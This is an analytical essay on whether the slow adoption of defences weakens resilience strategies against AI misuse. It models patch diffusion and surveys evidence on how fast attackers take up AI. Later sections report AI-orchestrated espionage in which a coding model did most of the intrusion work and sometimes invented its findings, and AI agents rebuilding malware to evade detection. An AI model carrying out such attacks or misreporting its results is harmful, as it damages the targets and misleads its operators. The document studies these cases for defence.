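# Slow adoption of defences as a weakness of resilience strategies against AI misuse

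## The resilience strategy and the objection that defences spread slowly

AI misuse is the deliberate use of artificial intelligence to do harm, such as breaking into computer networks, defrauding people or, in the gravest case under discussion, helping to make a biological weapon. Governments and companies have two broad ways to respond. Nonproliferation limits who can obtain powerful AI capabilities, through export controls on chips, licences for developers or a ban on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. With a resilience strategy, governments and companies accept that the capabilities will spread and reduce harm by strengthening society's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from attacks, wherever they come from. A government can do some of both, and the dispute is mostly about which to rely on more.

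A resilience strategy works only if institutions install defences, and many of those that attackers could target do so slowly. If attackers get powerful AI within months but their targets take years to install defences, the delay seriously weakens the strategy.

### Adapting to AI instead of containing it

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) gave an early statement of the strategy in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They distinguish interventions that modify capabilities, by changing what AI systems can do or who can access them, from adaptation, which reduces the harm expected from a capability once it has spread to a given extent. Climate policy similarly distinguishes cutting emissions from adjusting to the warming that still occurs. They argued for adaptation partly because training a model of a given capability gets cheaper over time. The computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3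 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more, and two years later Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3. Controls on a fixed level of capability therefore have to cover ever smaller developers, and perhaps someday individuals.

Bernardi and colleagues describe five stages by which a capability leads to harm: someone develops it, it spreads, someone uses it harmfully, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Adaptation acts on the last three. Suppose a criminal uses a language model to write deceptive emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The company can make staff contact details harder to find (avoidance), train employees and restrict who may open sensitive files (defence), and mix false documents in with the real ones so that stolen files are less useful (remedy).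 Bernardi and colleagues reserve the word "resilience" for society's capacity to keep adapting by spotting risks, choosing responses, putting them into practice and checking whether they work.

They expected that responses would be hard to put into practice. They pointed out that society took decades to act against smoking after its harms were common knowledge, and said AI may create problems faster than institutions can deal with them. They offered adaptation as a complement to controls on AI, and wanted companies to release new systems in stages so that everyone else had time to prepare.

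### The case in "AI as Normal Technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make resilience the main approach to catastrophic risk from AI, which they treat as a general-purpose technology like electricity and the internet. They define resilience as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm", a definition taken from Marchant and Stevens, who had compared resilience with risk analysis, precaution and liability as ways to govern a new technology. A resilient system changes under a shock but keeps its core functions. With AI, the shock might be a jump in what attackers can do, or the theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters). Narayanan and Kapoor want society to prepare for such shocks so that they are less likely to cause harm and any harm is less severe.

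Narayanan and Kapoor sort the measures into four groups. The broadest protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets. The second builds the capacity that defences and good policy require, through research on risks, transparency from developers and technical expertise in government. The third is more direct and covers early warning systems, defences against known risks, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, and incentives for defenders to adopt AI. They regard these three groups as worth pursuing whatever AI turns out to be. The fourth depends on their own view of AI. It includes open model releases, competition between developers and wide availability of AI for defence, which would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would pursue this group cautiously and stay ready to change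 course.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against building the defence into the model itself, because a model lacks context. A model that receives a request for a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, since the malice lies in how an attacker combines tasks that look harmless one by one. Training models to refuse will therefore either block legitimate work or fail against a determined attacker. Email filters, browser warnings and operating-system protections work no matter who or what wrote the message. For biological threats, they would place defences at the points where someone has to buy materials or order genetic sequences. They also expect AI to help defenders search their own systems for weaknesses and repair them before an attack.

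They argue that nonproliferation is unenforceable and brittle. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, training costs keep falling, and criminals ignore licences, so a government would have to keep tightening its limits for them to work. Restriction also concentrates the market. When many applications rely on one model, a single weakness exposes them all, much as worms exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If the model's weights leak, the restriction fails at once, and society may have neglected its other defences.

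### Why they expect AI to spread slowly

In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate claim about the speed of AI's economic effects. They distinguish the invention of a method, the products that companies build on it, the decision of a person or firm to adopt a product, and diffusion, the wider process through which adoption grows. They argue that diffusion takes decades because organisations have to rearrange themselves around a new technology. In their main example, electrification, electric power had little effect on productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station. The gains came when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they organised, hired and trained workers.

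Where mistakes have serious consequences, caution delays adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, and most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis did well in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. They also stress that adoption means people using software, not just having access to it. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but that use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

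The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects far faster change, disputes that adoption is slow. It argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, not the most cautious. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their hospitals' procurement offices. This is a good point about the benefits of AI, but it applies less to protection, because an attacker can pick the most cautious hospital, and doctors' use of chatbots does not keep a hospital's servers updated.

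### The objection in steps

That remark about use and availability applies to defences as much as to chatbots, and the objection to the resilience strategy starts there.

1. The harm that an attack does depends on the defences in use at the target, not on the defences that someone has invented.
2. Hospitals, utilities, banks and public agencies adopt defences through the same budgets, approvals and habits that slow their adoption of everything else.
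3. Attackers need no such process. One person or a small group can start using a new tool as soon as they can get it.
4. Therefore slow diffusion gives no comfort about misuse. It may make misuse worse, because new capabilities reach attackers while protection is still on its way to the targets.

The opening premise is close to a truism, but its practical meaning differs between software, infrastructure, biology and fraud. In software, a flaw (or vulnerability) is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use, an exploit is a working way to use it, and a patch is the correction sent out by the program's maker. A patch protects a machine only once the owner installs it. The US cyber agency CISA keeps a list of known exploited vulnerabilities (the KEV list), meaning flaws that attackers have demonstrably used. In infrastructure, much of what needs protecting is operational technology, the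 computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and generators, and a fix can mean replacing the equipment. Biological defence requires disease surveillance to be running and suppliers to be screening their orders. Fraud controls work only at the banks and telephone companies that have switched them on.

Software is already a large example of defences being invented faster than they are used. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update on its programme to secure critical software, the AI company Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. According to the company, progress used to be limited by how fast flaws could be found, but is now limited by how fast people can verify, disclose and patch them.

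Some institutions adopt defences much more slowly than others. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) use the term "trailing-edge organisations" for those that rely on old software, staff their security roles poorly and struggle to follow best practice. They accept that some well-equipped companies may benefit from advanced defences, but say that most companies are not well equipped. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving defenders preferential access to AI, similarly argues that leading organisations have strong commercial reasons to adopt AI for defence, so the market will drive some of their adoption, while less mature operators of critical systems lack those incentives. *The dual use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if only AI labs and large enterprises get good defensive AI, local schools and mid-sized firms will face faster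 attacks with the protection they had before.

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming integral to US critical infrastructure and that its adoption is outrunning the ability to guard against the risks. If they are right, operators can adopt a productive technology quickly and still be late with the protection it calls for. The second premise would need amending to reflect this, which would not help the resilience strategy.

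The premise about attackers concerns what they need, not what they currently do. Most of them have not taken up generative AI, according to *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), a polemic against the security industry's marketing by the security researcher MalwareTech. Language models are slow compared with ordinary code, and most criminals have no interest in working at the cutting edge. This is a fair correction to the view that AI-driven attacks are already everywhere, but it is not very reassuring, because attackers who hold back do so by choice and can change their minds without needing procurement approval.

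### The reply to Derek Thompson

Narayanan and Kapoor have answered a very similar objection. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson praised their essay and agreed that the economic evidence so far seemed to fit it, but asked what would follow if it were wrong. By their account, he concluded that AI is abnormal because its dangers can emerge without even its developers foreseeing them, and that this justifies extraordinary government action, including restrictions on what companies may release.

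Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) replied two weeks later, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, that slow diffusion supports their view of the labour market, whereas their view of misuse rests on the offence-defence balance (whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more) and on society's ability to build resilience. They fully accept the third premise, that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. They also accept that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are under-defended and will be at risk, and that efforts such as Project Glasswing are not enough on their own.

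Kapoor and Narayanan base their confidence in resilience on the history of the internet. Worms once did billions of dollars of damage, and the remedy was better security rather than restrictions on computers. Companies paid people to report flaws, hardened browsers and operating systems, automated their testing and got better at patching. Tools that could find flaws on a scale no human could match were freely available, and defenders adopted them. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was difficult. For a while fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading websites, and government help with security might have prevented some of the harm. The US National Academies, in an expert consultation on AI and cybersecurity, treat the same period as a warning, because digital systems spread faster than the practices for securing them, and societies now depend on those systems far more. Both readings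 fit the facts, since the defences did come, but after the damage.

They think restriction, by contrast, would gain little time. Nuclear nonproliferation could at least control enriched uranium, but AI has no such physical bottleneck. They put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. They accept that limits on access might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders longer to prepare, but they want the main effort to go into resilience. They acknowledge that governments have not made that effort. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they call the US record underwhelming. Part of the reason is that the benefits are spread so widely that each party tends to invest too little, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

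### Whether the two claims conflict

The claims are consistent as the 2026 reply states them. Someone can believe that an accountancy firm will need twenty years to reorganise around AI and that good email filters will stop most AI-written fraud. The misuse argument does not rely on slow diffusion, so it can still hold even if slow diffusion gives no protection against attackers.

An earlier summary is harder to reconcile with the reply. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, so there is less need to worry about how fast capabilities develop. But the deployment that matters for misuse is the attacker's, which they now agree can be quick. The speed of development then matters a great deal, because it determines how soon slow institutions need their protection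 in place.

The claim that defenders can find and fix weaknesses first also holds best where the same organisation does both. A hospital that runs another company's software has to wait for the fix and then install it, and the offence-defence balance of the underlying technology does not guarantee that the hospital will. Narayanan and Kapoor partly acknowledged this in 2025 when they listed incentives for defenders to adopt AI among their measures, since these would be unnecessary if defenders adopted it anyway.

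The resilience strategy survives this objection, but it depends on governments or others deliberately investing in defences for places that would otherwise get them late. It is uncertain whether such investment would achieve enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little concrete evidence on how well resilience measures work against AI risks. The objection also doesn't make a case for nonproliferation. If restriction delays attackers by a few months and a water utility needs years to replace its controllers, the utility is exposed under either policy.

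## How to measure the gap between attack and defence

Two numbers describe most of the gap between attack and defence, namely how quickly a defence reaches the systems that will eventually have it and what share of systems it never reaches. On the first day, an unpatched system looks the same whether it will be patched late or never, but the two cases call for different remedies. The statement that attackers move in months and defenders in years is too vague for comparing a software patch with a fraud control, or for judging whether a policy would help.

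### A simple model of adoption

Suppose a defence becomes available on day 0. Let F(t) be the share of systems on which it is installed and working t days later, with

F(t) = c(1 − 2^(−t/h)).

Here c is coverage, the share of systems that ever get the defence. The unprotected remainder, 1 − c, is the share that never get it or get it only when their owners replace them. The half-life h is the number of days it takes half of the eventual adopters to install the defence. The share still exposed is 1 − F(t), which falls towards a floor of 1 − c.

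For a single system, the exposure window runs from the day attackers can use the weakness to the day the owner installs the protection. If attackers can act from day 10 and a clinic patches on day 45, its window is 35 days. Total exposure is the area under 1 − F(t) from the day attackers can act, a, to the day the counting stops, T. It equals the average number of days that a system spends exposed in that period, and when a is zero or later it comes to

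(1 − c)(T − a) + c(h / 0.693)(2^(−a/h) − 2^(−T/h)).

The left-hand term comes from systems that never adopt the defence, and it grows for as long as exposure is measured. The other term comes from delay among eventual adopters, and it levels off as they adopt. If attackers start before the defence exists, every system is exposed in the meantime, and each day of the attackers' lead adds a full day to the average exposure per system.

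The figures in this table are illustrative and describe no real flaw. Attackers can act from day 0.

| | Exposed on day 3 | Day 30 | Day 90 | Day 365 | Average days exposed, first 90 days | Average days exposed, first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 30 days, c = 0.80 | 95% | 60% | 30% | 20% | 48 | 108 |
| h = 15 days, c = 0.80 | 90% | 40% | 21% | 20% | 35 | 90 |
| h = 30 days, c = 0.98 | 93% | 51% | 14% | 2% | 39 | 50 |

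Until about day 65, halving the adoption half-life leaves fewer systems exposed than raising coverage from 80% to 98%. After that, the higher coverage leaves fewer exposed. Over the first year, higher coverage saves the average system 58 days of exposure, compared with 17 for faster adoption. These figures don't account for cost, and reaching the additional 18% of systems may be far more expensive than speeding up adoption among the first 80%.

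The day-3 column is discouraging, because at 80% coverage the half-life would have to be about two days for half of all systems to be safe by then. Attackers often do act while few systems are patched. *The Attack of the Clones*, by Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, found that for the median flaw, at most 14% of vulnerable machines had the patch when exploits came out.

A half-life of 30 days is at least plausible for software, since Cyentia's *Patching, Fast and Slow* reports that flaws in its data have a half-life of about a month, followed by a long tail. Older evidence supports the shape of the curve. Rescorla (2003), in *Security holes... Who cares?*, repeatedly checked 891 web servers after the announcement of a serious flaw in a common encryption library. Over the first month, the percentage still vulnerable closely followed 36e^(−0.11t) + 60, which gives a half-life of about six days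 and a remainder of about 60%. The administrators who acted in that month mostly did so quickly, but the majority did nothing. After a worm that used the flaw began to spread, there was a second wave of patching, and the fitted remainder fell to about 33%. The size of the remainder therefore depends partly on owners' choices, and many owners chose to patch only when the attacks began.

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, used the same kind of curve for patch installation, with a half-life of about 100 days. They modelled the chance that someone has written a working exploit as rising gradually, instead of having attackers start on a fixed day. For flaws that become public before a patch exists, the share of systems open to attack peaks at 41% on day 55 and is still 8.5% after a year.

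They then varied how quickly exploits were written and how quickly patches were written and installed. Writing patches instantly changed little, because developers already finish most patches before disclosure and many of the rest soon after. Writing exploits instantly made matters much worse. Installing patches five times faster helped more than writing them faster, and it shortened exposure considerably even when exploits were instant. However, their curve assumes that every owner eventually patches, so 8.5% is probably too low for any population in which some never do.

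### Why emergency fixes do not follow the usual S-curve

Most new technologies spread slowly at first, then faster as they become familiar, then slowly again when few non-adopters are left. In *Models of Technology Diffusion*, Geroski treats this S-curve as the main fact that theories of diffusion have to explain. The most common explanation is that people can't adopt a technology until they learn about it from someone else, so it spreads like an epidemic. The leading alternative is that firms differ in their goals and abilities and so want the technology at different times.

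Protective measures can spread very slowly, even by these standards. In *Diffusion of Innovations*, Rogers (2003) gives the example of scurvy, which killed more sailors on early long voyages than warfare did. In 1601 an English captain gave lemon juice to the crew of one of his four ships. That crew stayed healthy, while 110 of the 278 men on the other three ships were dead by the halfway point. The British Navy adopted citrus in 1795 and the merchant marine in 1865, although the Navy readily took up new ships and guns in the meantime. In *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, Rogers (2002) attributes part of the slowness to delayed rewards, since the adopter has to act now to avoid something unwanted later.

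Frank Bass gave the S-curve a widely used mathematical form in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), which he tested on the sales of eleven products. In the version set out by Young (2009), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, the rate of new adoption is

(γ + λp)(1 − p),

where p is the share that has already adopted, λ is the strength of influence from earlier adopters, and γ is the strength of outside sources such as advertising. If adoption depends almost entirely on earlier adopters, the result is an S-curve. If λ is zero, so that everyone hears from the outside source and merely takes time to act, the curve is steepest on the first day and flattens from then on. That is the shape of F(t). Young proved that it stays this way however much people differ in speed, because the quick ones act first and leave the slow ones behind.

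An emergency patch is close to that case. The software's maker announces it to all customers on the same day, and administrators already know what a patch is without seeing others use one. A new kind of defence, such as AI tools for checking code or a screening system for genetic orders, is more likely to follow an S-curve, and F(t) would then overstate how many systems are protected early on. Suppose one defence follows F(t) with full coverage, another follows an S-curve starting at 1%, and both reach half of all systems on the same date. Halfway to that date, the first protects 29% of systems and the second 9%.

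Adoption can also stall when organisations wait for one another. In Young's model, each member of a population adopts once the share of others who have adopted reaches its own threshold. Adoption stops at the first level where no remaining member's threshold has been reached, which is 50% in one of his examples. Some organisations still without a defence may therefore be able to install it but be waiting for their peers, and getting a few of them to adopt could lead others to follow.

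### When both sides invest more

AI may strengthen attackers and defenders at the same time, and the adoption curve alone cannot show which side gains more. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several meanings of the offence-defence balance, including the incentive to attack, relative spending, the extent of damage and the difficulty of an attack. It argues that an overall verdict on which side the balance favours is of little use, since the goal is to shift it towards defence either way.

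In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examined whether attackers or defenders benefit when both sides increase their investment in proportion. For ground invasions and the discovery of software flaws, they found that this growth helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

Their software model concerns zero-days, flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. A system contains N flaws, and each side finds a random selection in proportion to its effort. If the attacker's effort A and the defender's effort D are both no greater than N, the attacker can expect to hold A(N − D)/N zero-days. With ten flaws and equal effort, the attacker expects 0.9 zero-days at an effort of 1. The number rises to 2.5 at an effort of 5, then falls to zero at 10, when the defender has found every flaw. When both sides search little, they seldom find the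 same flaws, so most of what the attacker finds are zero-days. When both search a lot, the defender has also found most of the flaws the attacker finds.

The same pattern appears wherever four conditions hold: an attack on a fully defended point yields almost nothing; the defender can, with enough investment, fully defend every point; lower investment leaves gaps; and the attack as a whole succeeds only if it succeeds at one or more points. Missile defence probably doesn't meet these conditions, because interceptors sometimes miss and a ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of them, so more missiles on both sides mean more hits. Garfinkel and Dafoe left phishing and attacks with pathogens to future work, so applying their result to fraud or biology requires further argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that offence already has the advantage in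 biosecurity, and says that AI may increase that advantage.

Even for software, defence gains the advantage only if the supply of flaws runs out. Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed that no new flaws appear during the period they considered, and said that defence has the advantage in the long run if defenders find most flaws faster than programmers introduce them. They also noted that automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help the defender.

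According to Lohn and Jackson, simple automated testing soon stops finding new flaws. But in the data they used on people who report flaws for rewards, discovery slowed so gradually that doubling the search time would produce roughly 50% more finds, with no sign of a limit. An AI system that searches as inventively as people do might keep finding flaws for years. The supply must be finite, but nobody knows whether current models are near the end of it.

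A more basic assumption is that the defender invests at all. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* makes this its main criticism of applying the scaling result to ordinary companies. In a UK government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication and 19% had given any staff cybersecurity training in the past year. Companies tend to raise their spending sharply only after a successful attack. Under the formula, with ten flaws and both efforts at 2, the attacker expects 1.6 zero-days. If the attacker's effort rises to 10 while the defender's stays at 2, the attacker expects 8.

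Garfinkel and Dafoe also treat everyone with an interest in patching as one defender, and in their model a flaw stops counting once that defender has found it. This leaves out the time it takes for, say, a hospital to install another company's fix. On the illustrative figures above, defenders could find all ten flaws and leave the attacker with no zero-days, but 60% of systems would still be exposed to each flaw a month after its patch came out.

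### What the adoption model leaves out

F(t) counts every system equally, so an abandoned test server counts as much as the computer that runs a hospital's pharmacy. Attackers choose targets they expect to gain from, so an average is a poor measure of harm if the valuable targets are also protected late. One remedy is to weight each system by the damage its loss would do. Within an organisation, one unpatched machine may be enough to let an attacker in. If 30% of machines are exposed and patching on each is independent, an organisation with ten machines has a 97% chance of having at least one exposed. Real patching is not independent, since one administrator often looks after all the machines, but the average still understates the chance that an organisation has at least one exposed machine.

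Exposure does not always lead to a breach. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) fits a curve in which the daily risk from a flaw declines as the flaw ages, so day 200 is less dangerous than day 2 and the simple area overweights later days. This favours speed over coverage, unless AI makes old flaws easy enough to exploit that they are worth an attacker's time again. Other defences may also stop an intruder who gets in. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), the chance of a breach depends heavily on how quickly defenders detect an intruder compared with how quickly the intruder gets past each layer. Defenders can improve that ratio by slowing intruders down, for instance with human approval for risky actions, limits on transfers or account lock-outs, but F(t) does not include these measures.

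The curve also only goes up, but Dumitraș (2015) notes that a patched machine becomes vulnerable again if someone installs an old version. The paper also notes that a computer may have several copies of the same faulty code, of which the owner patches only one.

Most importantly for AI, new flaws keep arriving. Suppose that one serious flaw becomes public each month, that the half-life is 30 days and that every owner patches eventually. Each flaw then stays open for 43 days on average, so a typical system has about 1.4 open flaws at any moment. If AI doubles the rate of discovery, that number doubles too, unless owners halve the half-life. If only 80% of systems ever receive each fix, permanently open flaws also accumulate, at an average of 2.4 per system each year even at the original rate of one new flaw a month. Finding and fixing flaws does stop attackers from using ones they might have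 discovered in secret, but only on the machines where someone installs the fix.

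## Whether attackers adopt AI faster than defenders

In the adoption model, exposure depends heavily on how soon attackers can first act. AI lets attackers act sooner only if they use it, and it speeds up protection only where defenders use it. Some attackers have adopted AI very quickly since late 2025, but most ordinary criminals apparently have not. A few defenders have adopted it as fast as any attacker.

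### What each side has to do first

An attacker needs access to a capable model, enough skill to direct it and, in most cases, a way to profit. Access is rarely the obstacle, since an attacker can pay for an account, steal someone else's or download an open-weight model. A hospital that wants an AI security tool has to fund it, go through procurement, test it alongside clinical systems, get it approved, connect it to the network and have staff who can act on the results.

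Organisations can be slow to fix weaknesses even when they know about them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* describes the credit agency Equifax, from which attackers took records on about 148 million Americans in 2017. Years earlier, an internal audit had found eight deficiencies in how the company managed patches and recommended automated patching tools and an accurate inventory of its systems. Equifax spent two years on a modernisation plan but still missed several of its main objectives before the attack. Two executives shared responsibility for the work, and their departments communicated badly.

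Criminals, like defenders, have to go through a process of adopting AI. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) treats cybercrime groups as small technology start-ups, which face many of the same pressures as legal ones but have no outside investors and poor information about what works. Much of what limits their growth is dull work such as administration, dealing with customers and turning stolen goods into cash. A model that writes code is little help to a gang whose main difficulty is getting cash for what it has stolen. Spies and political activists don't need to make a profit, so they can benefit from a better model sooner than criminals can.

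### Why cheaper attacks matter most to weak targets

Many poorly defended organisations have escaped serious attack because attackers did not think them worth the effort. Murphy and Stone argued in August 2025 that AI will end this protection. In their account, attackers go ahead when they expect to gain more than they spend, and skilled labour is the scarce input because there are far more vulnerable companies than people trained to attack them. A company that spends little on security may therefore have made a reasonable bet. Many British companies seem to have made that bet, since only 32% of businesses in the UK government survey that Murphy and Stone use had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks of release.

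Suppose an attack on a small firm takes £5,000 of skilled labour, succeeds one time in ten and brings in £20,000 when it does. The expected return is £2,000, so a rational criminal leaves the firm alone. If AI cuts the labour cost to £500, the attack becomes worthwhile, although the firm's defences are the same and the attack is no more likely to succeed. (The figures are invented.)

Murphy and Stone expect the cost of attacks to fall because attackers can leave more of the work to AI and people with little training will be able to take part. They also expect AI to remove some of the habits and reused tools that investigators use to identify attackers, which would weaken deterrence. Attackers would produce exploits sooner after a flaw becomes public, so a trailing-edge organisation that caught up with today's best practice might still be too slow.

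People who see slow adoption as a weakness of resilience strategies accept that AI helps defenders too. Small companies will gain when their suppliers use it to write safer software. But tools that keep an inventory of machines or monitor a network for intruders have to be fitted to each company's systems, which is expensive and slow. If a wave of attacks led thousands of companies to invest in defences at once, they would also compete for the same scarce security staff.

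The argument is persuasive about the direction of change but less so about its size. The survey shows that defences are poor, but not that more attackers have begun to exploit them. Murphy and Stone also assume that criminals will get capable models without effective safeguards. And if cashing out is what mainly limits many gangs, as the work of Hughes and colleagues suggests, cheaper intrusions will produce fewer additional attacks than the fall in labour costs alone would imply.

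### Intrusions that AI largely carried out

The best evidence of fast adoption by attackers comes from Anthropic, which can see how they use its models. In September 2025 it detected a group it attributes to the Chinese state using its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a handful of the intrusions succeeded and AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

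People still picked the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen credentials inside a network and the final choice of data to take. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. The model often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic regarded this as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

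Within a year, a much wider range of people were working this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026:

- A suspected Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had recognised its malware and rebuilt the malware when they had.
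- Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data for extortion, went from first access to bulk theft within hours at one software company. Another affiliate breached a single software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers.
- A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations and kept a search for new flaws running while its members were away.
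- One French-speaking activist went after European political parties, media and think tanks, using stolen access to AI for a month.

One ShinyHunters affiliate searched 1.8 million Android apps for exposed credentials. This supports Murphy and Stone, because an attacker searching on that scale doesn't have to decide that a particular small company is worth attacking.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were the most notable it had found, and it says they are not typical. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, selected because there was enough detail to classify them. Most were using AI to prepare for attacks. Of the 832 users, 69% had sought help developing tools such as malware, but only 6.5% had used AI to move from machine to machine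 inside a victim's network.

However, the share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The sample also includes only people banned for misusing one company's AI, so it can't be used to estimate what proportion of all attackers use AI.

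### How quickly attackers exploit new flaws

If AI were already speeding up attackers in general, time to exploit should be falling. It is falling on some measures, but security companies measure it between different events. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers more than 500,000 hours of incident investigations by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) uses the security company VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws, which is longer than CISA's.

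| Source | Measure | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher | Mean time from a patch's release to first exploitation | Flaws studied by Mandiant and Google | −7 days in 2025 |
| Garrity | Median time from a flaw's publication to first evidence of exploitation | 884 flaws in 2025, 495 in the first half of 2026 | 120 days, then 80 |
| Garrity | Share exploited on or before the day of publication | The same flaws | 28.9%, then 23.4% |

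The mean can be −7 days even if attackers exploit most flaws only after the patch is released. For example, if they first exploit nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the mean is −7. The figure also covers only exploited flaws, and most published flaws are never exploited.

Garrity's median fell by a third, while a smaller share of flaws came under attack by publication day. The counts by age in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) explain how both can be true. The share of exploited flaws that were more than a year old when first attacked fell from 36% in 2025 to 30% in 2026, and the share between one month and one year old rose. The share attacked within a month of publication barely changed, from 38% to 39%. The median therefore fell even though attacks in the first month, when defenders have least time to respond, did not clearly speed up.

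Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* gives a third measure, the median time until a flaw appears on CISA's KEV list, which fell from 8.5 days to 5. This number would also fall if CISA listed flaws faster, so it is weak evidence about attackers.

Much of the acceleration came before AI could have caused it. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) reproduces a series in which the mean time to exploit fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 by 2024. Criminals have also become faster by reorganising. Some groups specialise in breaking in and pass their access to others, who steal data or demand a ransom. The median time before the hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in. Kutscher concludes that 2025 was not the year in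 which breaches were the direct result of AI, and that most successful intrusions still came from human and organisational failures.

Attackers also did not keep up with the growth in newly published flaws in early 2026. Garrity found that published flaws rose by 45% on the previous six months, while newly exploited flaws rose by 10%. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. However, this does not show how many attackers used AI to exploit flaws. Evidence of exploitation also often emerges months late, so the 2026 counts of exploited flaws will grow.

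Attackers' potential use of AI is more worrying than the use recorded in these data. In tests by Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches without human help. According to *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, its researchers later used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to turn published fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. A security researcher quoted in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* described an attacker who produced an exploit nine hours after disclosure and used it against government customers, but this is a single case reported by a company that sells security.

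### Criminals who see little use for AI

Hughes and colleagues looked for AI adoption among ordinary cybercriminals, using a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years. They found plenty of interest in AI but little disruption. Skilled members used chatbots much as other programmers do, to check errors and look up code. Beginners got little from them because ready-made scripts already did what they wanted and were easier to use. Besides instruction, newcomers joined forums for company and status, which a chatbot doesn't offer.

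AI had made more difference in businesses that were already highly automated, including social media bots, the manipulation of search results and some romance scams. The study also found encouraging signs that the safeguards on commercial models were limiting new kinds of harm.

This is compatible with Anthropic's cases, because Hughes and colleagues excluded states and serious organised crime, while Anthropic sees only attackers who have chosen to use AI. The forum study is also older than several of Anthropic's cases, having appeared in March 2026, a month before the release of Mythos Preview. Its finding that beginners gain little could quickly go out of date if criminals start selling tools that need no skill.

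Official assessments lean towards greater concern. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, made the fairly modest claim that criminals and state-associated groups were using AI to assist their operations. By June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) were warning that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads their call to action as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful offensive AI from malicious actors.

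### How far open-weight models trail

An attacker who uses a commercial model risks being noticed and banned. Once a model's weights are published, the developer can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model, and users can remove its safeguards. The time the best open-weight models take to match the best closed ones therefore indicates roughly how soon ordinary attackers can use a new capability without restrictions.

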